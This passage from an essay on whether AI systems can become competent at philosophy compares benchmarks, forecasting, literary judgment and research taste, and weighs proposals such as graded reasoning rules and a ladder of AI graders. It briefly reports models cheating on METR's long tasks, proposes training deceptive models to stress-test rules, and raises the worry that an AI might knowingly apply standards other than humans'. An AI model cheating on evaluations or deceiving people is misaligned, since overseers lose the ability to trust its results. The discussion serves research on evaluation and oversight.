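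An experiment with the model Kimi K2.6 shows how easily training can change such opinions. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained it on games in which a player faces a copy of itself. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when researchers asked it in the abstract. Rewards in a game changed its philosophical opinion without any new argument. If developers train their models in similar ways, agreement among those models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. This is a problem for any scheme that trusts the philosophical answers AI systems agree on.

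### Progress compared with mathematics and code

Several models have both an LMCA score and a time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time. The horizons are listed in a comment on *tdko's Shortform*. The last column shows the share of the loss from random guessing that each model eliminated when ranking critiques.

| Model | Software time horizon | Loss removed on LMCA |
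|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 54% |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 43% |
| o4-mini | 78 minutes | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 minutes | 43% |

The models that were better at software were mostly better at judging arguments too, but the differences between neighbouring rows are well within the margin of error. All five models came out in 2025, so the table can't show a long trend.

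Time horizons have grown quickly since then, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of only 27 minutes at 80% reliability. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Even the lower figure is five times GPT-5's horizon. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, by contrast, have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024.

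The straight-line rise in scores shows that conceptual reasoning is still improving, but not whether it is keeping pace with software, where the measure is task length and growth is by doubling. Task length has no maximum, while a score with a maximum of about 91 can't keep doubling. A model whose underlying ability improved at the same rate in both domains could therefore produce both curves.

Mathematics is even harder to compare. Anthropic reports that mathematical reasoning improved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and again to Opus 5.5, during the same months that its models were improving on the index. AI has also proved theorems that no human had managed to prove, and no score on the index could record an equivalent achievement in philosophy. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will begin to reach their ceiling around August 2027. That would be about two years after AI reached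 gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, but the comparison holds only if agreeing with a few expert raters is a similar achievement.

### Philosophers' impressions

In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog judged models' answers to philosophical questions to be better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students or professional philosophers. This is one person's impression, without a blind comparison or a fixed set of questions. It is still useful, because LMCA's scores measure only how well models judge objections, while a philosopher also has to think of them. LMCA can also be run with one model writing a new objection and another rating it, but its index doesn't yet include this.

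When Cooper rechecked her LMCA ratings in the agreement test, she could compare them with those of the best AI judges, but she felt this added little beyond rereading the arguments. The raters also noticed that models sometimes seemed to make a good point by accident, then continued in a way that showed they hadn't understood it. Both impressions date from 2025 and may no longer hold for the newest models.

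### A model better than its raters

LMCA's only ground truth is its raters' opinions, so a model with better judgment than the raters would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Philosophers' impressions have the same weakness.

The estimated ceiling of 85 allows for random errors in the ratings, but not for mistakes the raters share. A judge who scored 85 would have a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, and so would account for 0.85², or about 72%, of their variation. Suppose that a fifth of this 72% comes from a shared prejudice unrelated to quality, such as a fondness for a certain kind of thought experiment. A judge who was always right would then account for only 58% of the variation and score about 76, while a model that had also learned the prejudice would score 85.

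The risk is real because the raters are a small group of collaborators, and Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. As a partial remedy, Cooper has reviewed her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI judges, and raters revise a score when somebody points out something they overlooked. A better model could therefore correct its raters if it explained its reasons well enough, but only where the explanation let them recognise the mistake.

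## What the four domains can and cannot predict about philosophy

Direct tests of philosophy can't detect mistakes that their raters share, so AI's record in other judgment-heavy domains is worth using as indirect evidence. An optimist could reason as follows:

1. Forecasting, literature, strategic advice and research taste lack fast feedback.
2. AI's judgment in these domains has improved as its general ability has grown.
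3. Philosophy also lacks fast feedback.
4. AI's philosophical competence will therefore improve as its general ability grows.

A pessimist could use the same form:

1. Forecasting, literature, strategic advice and research taste lack fast feedback.
2. AI's judgment in these domains has lagged behind its mathematics and programming.
3. Philosophy also lacks fast feedback.
4. AI's philosophical competence will therefore lag behind its mathematics and programming.

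Both conclusions could be true, because a skill can improve every year and still fall further behind another. They conflict only if the optimist also claims that philosophical competence will arrive in time to be useful, or the pessimist also claims that the lag will be permanent, and neither claim follows from the premises.

Both arguments also depend on the assumption that similar feedback leads to similar results. But AI has caught up with superforecasters, while most models still choose between research proposals at about chance level. Since two domains without fast feedback differ this much, philosophy could differ from both.

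### Where the premises hold

The first premise is truer of people than of AI developers, who can score forecasts of past events immediately and many AI experiments within minutes. But feedback on a company's strategy or the importance of a research problem is slow.

The optimist's second premise has good support in forecasting and in AI experiments, where researchers have tested successive generations of models. There is no comparable series of tests for fiction, and the evidence on strategic advice is too thin to show a trend. On research proposals, only one of 19 models did better than chance. So the optimist's first two premises are seldom both well supported in the same domain. AI has clearly improved where developers can get scores quickly, but there is hardly any record of whether it has improved elsewhere.

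The pessimist has a similar problem. Trained writers came to prefer AI prose after the models were cheaply fine-tuned, so part of the lag may only reflect which skills developers have tried to train. The pessimist also measures the lag against mathematics, where AI advanced so fast in 2026 that almost any other subject would seem to lag.

The third premise is true, but it understates the difficulty, because in philosophy a decisive verdict may never come.

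### Research that nobody can test yet

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" research, a measurement shows whether the work succeeded. In normal science, experiments and mathematics limit what researchers can reasonably believe, though they still have to interpret the results. In conceptual research, neither empirical tests nor formal methods help much when people need to evaluate the work, so they can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and certain political debates.

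This definition classifies research by how people can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. A claim about 2040 counts as conceptual research only until 2040, when people can check it. By the same standard, choosing a company's strategy and judging an untried research proposal are mostly conceptual, while improving a training recipe against a known score is not.

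Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements in it are widespread and hard to resolve. He adds that philosophers often agree about which work is excellent even when they disagree about the answers. This agreement might be enough to train an AI to work at the level of the best human philosophers, but he still sees their disagreement about the answers as a reason for pessimism.

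Conceptual research may be easier to automate in one respect, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to make philosophical progress quickly once it can make any. But speed helps only if later thoughts tend to correct earlier ones; otherwise, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a philosopher would reach the wrong conclusion sooner.

A commenter on the essay at Forethought doubts that philosophers can do without evidence. The commenter argues that people believe stars still exist after leaving the observable universe because of well-tested physics, not pure thought, and that ethics is no different. This is a good point about questions that science constrains, such as the nature of time, but it is less convincing for ethics, where two people can accept all the same physics and still disagree about killing one person to save five.

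### How the other domains differ from philosophy

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. Someone who can't yet check a forecast about 2040 can still grade the same forecaster on questions that resolve sooner or have already resolved. A philosopher can observe how opinions change and where they converge, but this doesn't show that the consensus is right. We can therefore trust a forecasting method because of its record before anyone understands why it works, but we can't do this for any method in ethics.

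Experiments correct mistakes in a similar way. A model with a poor theory of how training works can still try ten training recipes and keep the one that performs best. We can't compare theories of justice this way without first deciding how to score them, and that decision already requires a view about justice.

Readers' enjoyment is part of what makes a story good, so a model that learns what readers enjoy learns something about quality. People disagree about whether ethics works this way. On one view, moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions. Bentham's Bulldog points out that AI could find moral facts more easily if this view is right. Carlsmith thinks much of ethics may depend on particular human ways of extending a moral idea to new cases. For example, people who agree about how to treat one another may still have to work out whether it is acceptable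 to use pigs in medical experiments, and there may be no single correct way to extend their agreement to that case.

If views like these are right, AI's success with readers is more relevant to ethics than it seems. But the blind tests recorded readers' reactions in one sitting, which are very different from what those readers would value after long reflection. These views also wouldn't make that success relevant to a question like whether God exists, since the answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

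### General ability or the eventual signal

If AI's forecasts improved because models became better at reasoning, philosophy should benefit as well, but it may not if the improvement came from developers using outcomes to see which systems worked. The two causes are hard to separate, because developers can learn from outcomes without training a model on them, for example by keeping only the systems that do well in forecasting tournaments.

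When TasteVal, the benchmark of AI experiments, hid the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5 both became less efficient. But Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about 9 times as efficient without it. The newer model's lead evidently didn't depend on seeing the score, which is evidence of general ability. However, four tasks is a very small sample, and both models had probably practised on many other tasks that did have scores. Skills learned that way might be little use on a problem where people disagree about what counts as success.

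A training experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers would train one copy of a model on mathematics and code, a second on resolved forecasts and a third on the same amount of ordinary text, then have all three judge philosophical objections. If the first two improved equally and the third didn't, general reasoning would be the likely cause. If only the forecasting copy improved, practice with uncertain outcomes would matter, and models could get that practice from forecasting before being used in philosophy. If neither improved, the gains in other domains probably came from feedback that isn't available in philosophy. The transfer experiments so far have mostly tested models on conversation and subjects with answer keys.

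GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at ranking critiques of philosophical arguments, and developers had probably not trained either model on the ratings used to score them. This is some evidence for the optimist, and it is more direct than any result in forecasting. Future gains will be harder to interpret, because developers now know about the test and can collect similar ratings for training.

### Testing methods of reasoning where answers are known

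Carl Shulman proposes carrying over methods of reasoning that work in checkable domains, even if skill doesn't transfer. He explained the details in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast.

Developers would write rules of reasoning in plain language. One rule might require a model to state its hypothesis before looking at the data. Another might require it to check whether it would accept the same argument if the argument favoured the other political party. A second model would check whether each answer followed the rules. Researchers would then measure how the rules affect accuracy on questions with knowable answers. They would keep the set of rules as small and simple as they could, because a long enough list could contain the answers.

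Next, researchers would test the rules by rewarding a model for deceiving people while following every rule. If deceptive models kept failing and honest ones succeeded, people could apply the same rules to philosophy with more confidence. Bentham's Bulldog describes a version that selects whole AI systems instead of rules.

Shulman's best evidence that simple rules can matter comes from science. He estimates that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study before anyone knows its results, and these studies have held up about as well as their authors said they would, so one change of procedure fixed much of the problem. But researchers learned this by repeating the studies, and nobody can test an argument about free will that way.

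He also suggests harder tests, such as whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. There are few such tests because there has been only one history. If researchers correct a model's answer about quantum mechanics, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons, so asking it to predict nuclear weapons no longer tests foresight.

Checkable questions would probably expose many bad habits, including wishful thinking and political bias, and removing those habits would help in philosophy too. Checkable questions are less useful for choosing between good methods. Suppose two sets of rules lead to different forecasts on only one question in 50, and in those cases the forecasts are 70% and 60%. Detecting a difference of that size took about 340 questions in the earlier example, so this comparison would need about 17,000. That is 68 weeks of ForecastBench's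 questions, even if they were all independent. Rules that differ only in how they treat moral intuitions might never lead to different forecasts, in which case no number of questions would separate them.

A deeper objection is that good starting intuitions may matter more than good methods. Two AI systems could reason flawlessly and forecast equally well, but one might start from the intuition that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's, and the other from the intuition that it matters very little. Both could become perfectly consistent and still disagree about farming. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might also produce better intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't. This is a good answer for errors that people already recognise as errors, but it doesn't help when philosophers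 disagree about whether an intuition is a bias or a moral insight.

A commenter at Forethought suggested using careful reasoning to adjust for the differences between checkable and uncheckable domains, and asking whether an AI's philosophical principles are plausible in their own right. Another reply proposed testing the systems on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. Both are sensible improvements, but people would need philosophical judgment to decide which principles are plausible or which cases are settled. The proposal would then depend less on the analogy with forecasting and more on how good those people's judgment is.

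### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes that each generation of AI grade the next. This relies on human judges from the beginning, because philosophers would grade the first systems. They would grade them on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether they reach conclusions the graders favour.

How far each generation can improve on the last depends on how much better than its own work a grader can reliably judge. Suppose human philosophers can reliably grade work up to 10 points better than their own on some scale of ability. If every later generation can also grade work 10 points better than its own, progress has no upper limit. If the margin halves each time, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. Bentham's Bulldog would be surprised if the graders' advantage stopped abruptly, but a gradual decline could also make progress level off.

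Errors can also accumulate. If each generation of graders has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 60%. A ladder in mathematics could still work after one bad grader because a proof checker would catch the resulting mistakes, but in philosophy the next grader would have learned its standards from the bad one.

The first grader may already be unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research on tasks with no clear criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed, would contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) goes further and argues that humans can't safely oversee powerful AI. The ladder's critics don't need a conclusion that strong, because the ladder fails if the graders'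 mistakes are consistent and training amplifies them.

Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, also doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough. A commenter on the written essay asked why anyone should believe that recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. The raters who scored critiques for LMCA resolved nearly all of their large disagreements through discussion, which partly answers the question. But they were judging short objections that they could understand. A grader of superhuman philosophy would also have to do something closer to confirming that an argument has no flaws left, which is harder than recognising a flaw once somebody points it out.

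Grading competence instead of conclusions may also fail to show which ethical theory is true. The best possible defender of Immanuel Kant's ethics may be no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian, in which case the ladder would improve both without showing which is right. Bentham's Bulldog expects that enough competence would eventually reveal the true theory, much as competence in biology reveals that evolution is true. The comparison is too favourable, because biologists had fossils and living species to examine, and ethics may have nothing equivalent.

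People could test the ladder before relying on it. Carlsmith suggests trying AI-assisted grading methods in fields where somebody knows the answer. Physicists who don't work on string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with help from an AI that has never seen them. For philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people catch them. Researchers could also run a ladder for several generations in mathematics with the answer key hidden, to see whether each new grader still rewarded correct work. Success in mathematics would be encouraging, though mathematicians agree about what counts as a mistake far more than philosophers do.

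### Dai's caution and the optimists' odds

Dai is unsure whether these proposals will fail. When a reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy from existing texts and human ratings, he replied that he was very uncertain and that this left a lot of room for risk. That position is reasonable when a failure might be permanent, but it is a better reason to prepare for a lag than to predict one.

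The same reader saw philosophy as one case of the general problem that training on human ratings rewards whatever looks good. Developers have strong reasons to solve this problem for business advice and science, and philosophy should benefit from their solutions. But although they can test a solution for business advice against later profits, they would have to trust that it also works in philosophy.

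Dai's interview with Forethought covered whether people need to solve *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works, before they trust AI with the biggest questions about the future. Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes definitions that could eventually help people judge whether an attempt at philosophy succeeded. A good enough definition would supply some of the missing feedback, but philosophers would first have to agree on it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others. If he is right, AI's record in other sciences is a better guide to philosophy than Dai allows, though that alone wouldn't give philosophy experiments.

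Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and expects AI to get closer to them than people do even if it falls short. In late 2025, 44 Metaculus forecasters together gave an 11% chance that the answer to will_aldred's (2024) related question, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, will be yes. The two estimates, neither of which is supported by a track record, are compatible because the first has no deadline and because solving philosophical competence is a much higher standard than surpassing human philosophers.

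Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default. His main worry is that it may not use that ability. A superintelligent AI could know how thoughtful people would judge a new form of manipulation and still apply some other standard. The evidence from the four domains is mostly about ability, so even a strong analogy between them and philosophy would not address this worry.

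### Which domains are closest to philosophy

The table ranks the domains by whether a verdict ever arrives and whether people must rely on argument until then. It splits research taste into choosing a problem and running experiments because the two provide such different feedback.

| Closeness to philosophy | Domain | Main similarity | Main difference | AI's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing research problems and proposals | Experts argue about importance, perhaps without ever settling it | Carrying out the project answers some of the questions | Mostly at chance level |
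| 2 | Literary quality | No later event gives a verdict | Readers' enjoyment is part of what makes a work good | Level with trained writers on short imitations, after special training |
| 3 | Strategic advice | Nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done | Trials across many companies can measure average results | Mixed, with no clear trend |
| 4 | Forecasting | People must act on distant or conditional forecasts before they can check them | Most test questions resolve within months | Level with superforecasters on short-range questions |
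| 5 | Running experiments with a known score | The researcher chooses freely among many approaches | The score arrives quickly | Ahead of the best experts |

Choosing research problems comes first because experts give reasons, answer objections and sometimes change their minds, much as philosophers do. Bowkis and colleagues also include it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Literature and strategy could be ranked in either order. Literature has no final verdict, but explicit argument plays a smaller part in judging a story, and models that wrote out their reasoning became worse at predicting readers' votes. Strategy depends on weighing reasons, as philosophy does, but a large enough trial can show which advice works.

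AI has generally done best in the domains least like philosophy, so its success at forecasting should raise expectations for philosophy only slightly. A clear rise in models' ability to choose research proposals would be more informative, particularly if nobody had trained them on experts' choices.

The less similar domains may still contribute skills. Carlsmith's list of abilities that philosophy draws on includes the calibration and humility of good forecasters, the creativity of science and art, and literature's sensitivity to language. An AI could learn each of these where feedback is available. It would still have to decide how much weight to give an intuition that conflicts with an otherwise attractive theory, and none of these domains offers reliably scored practice at that.
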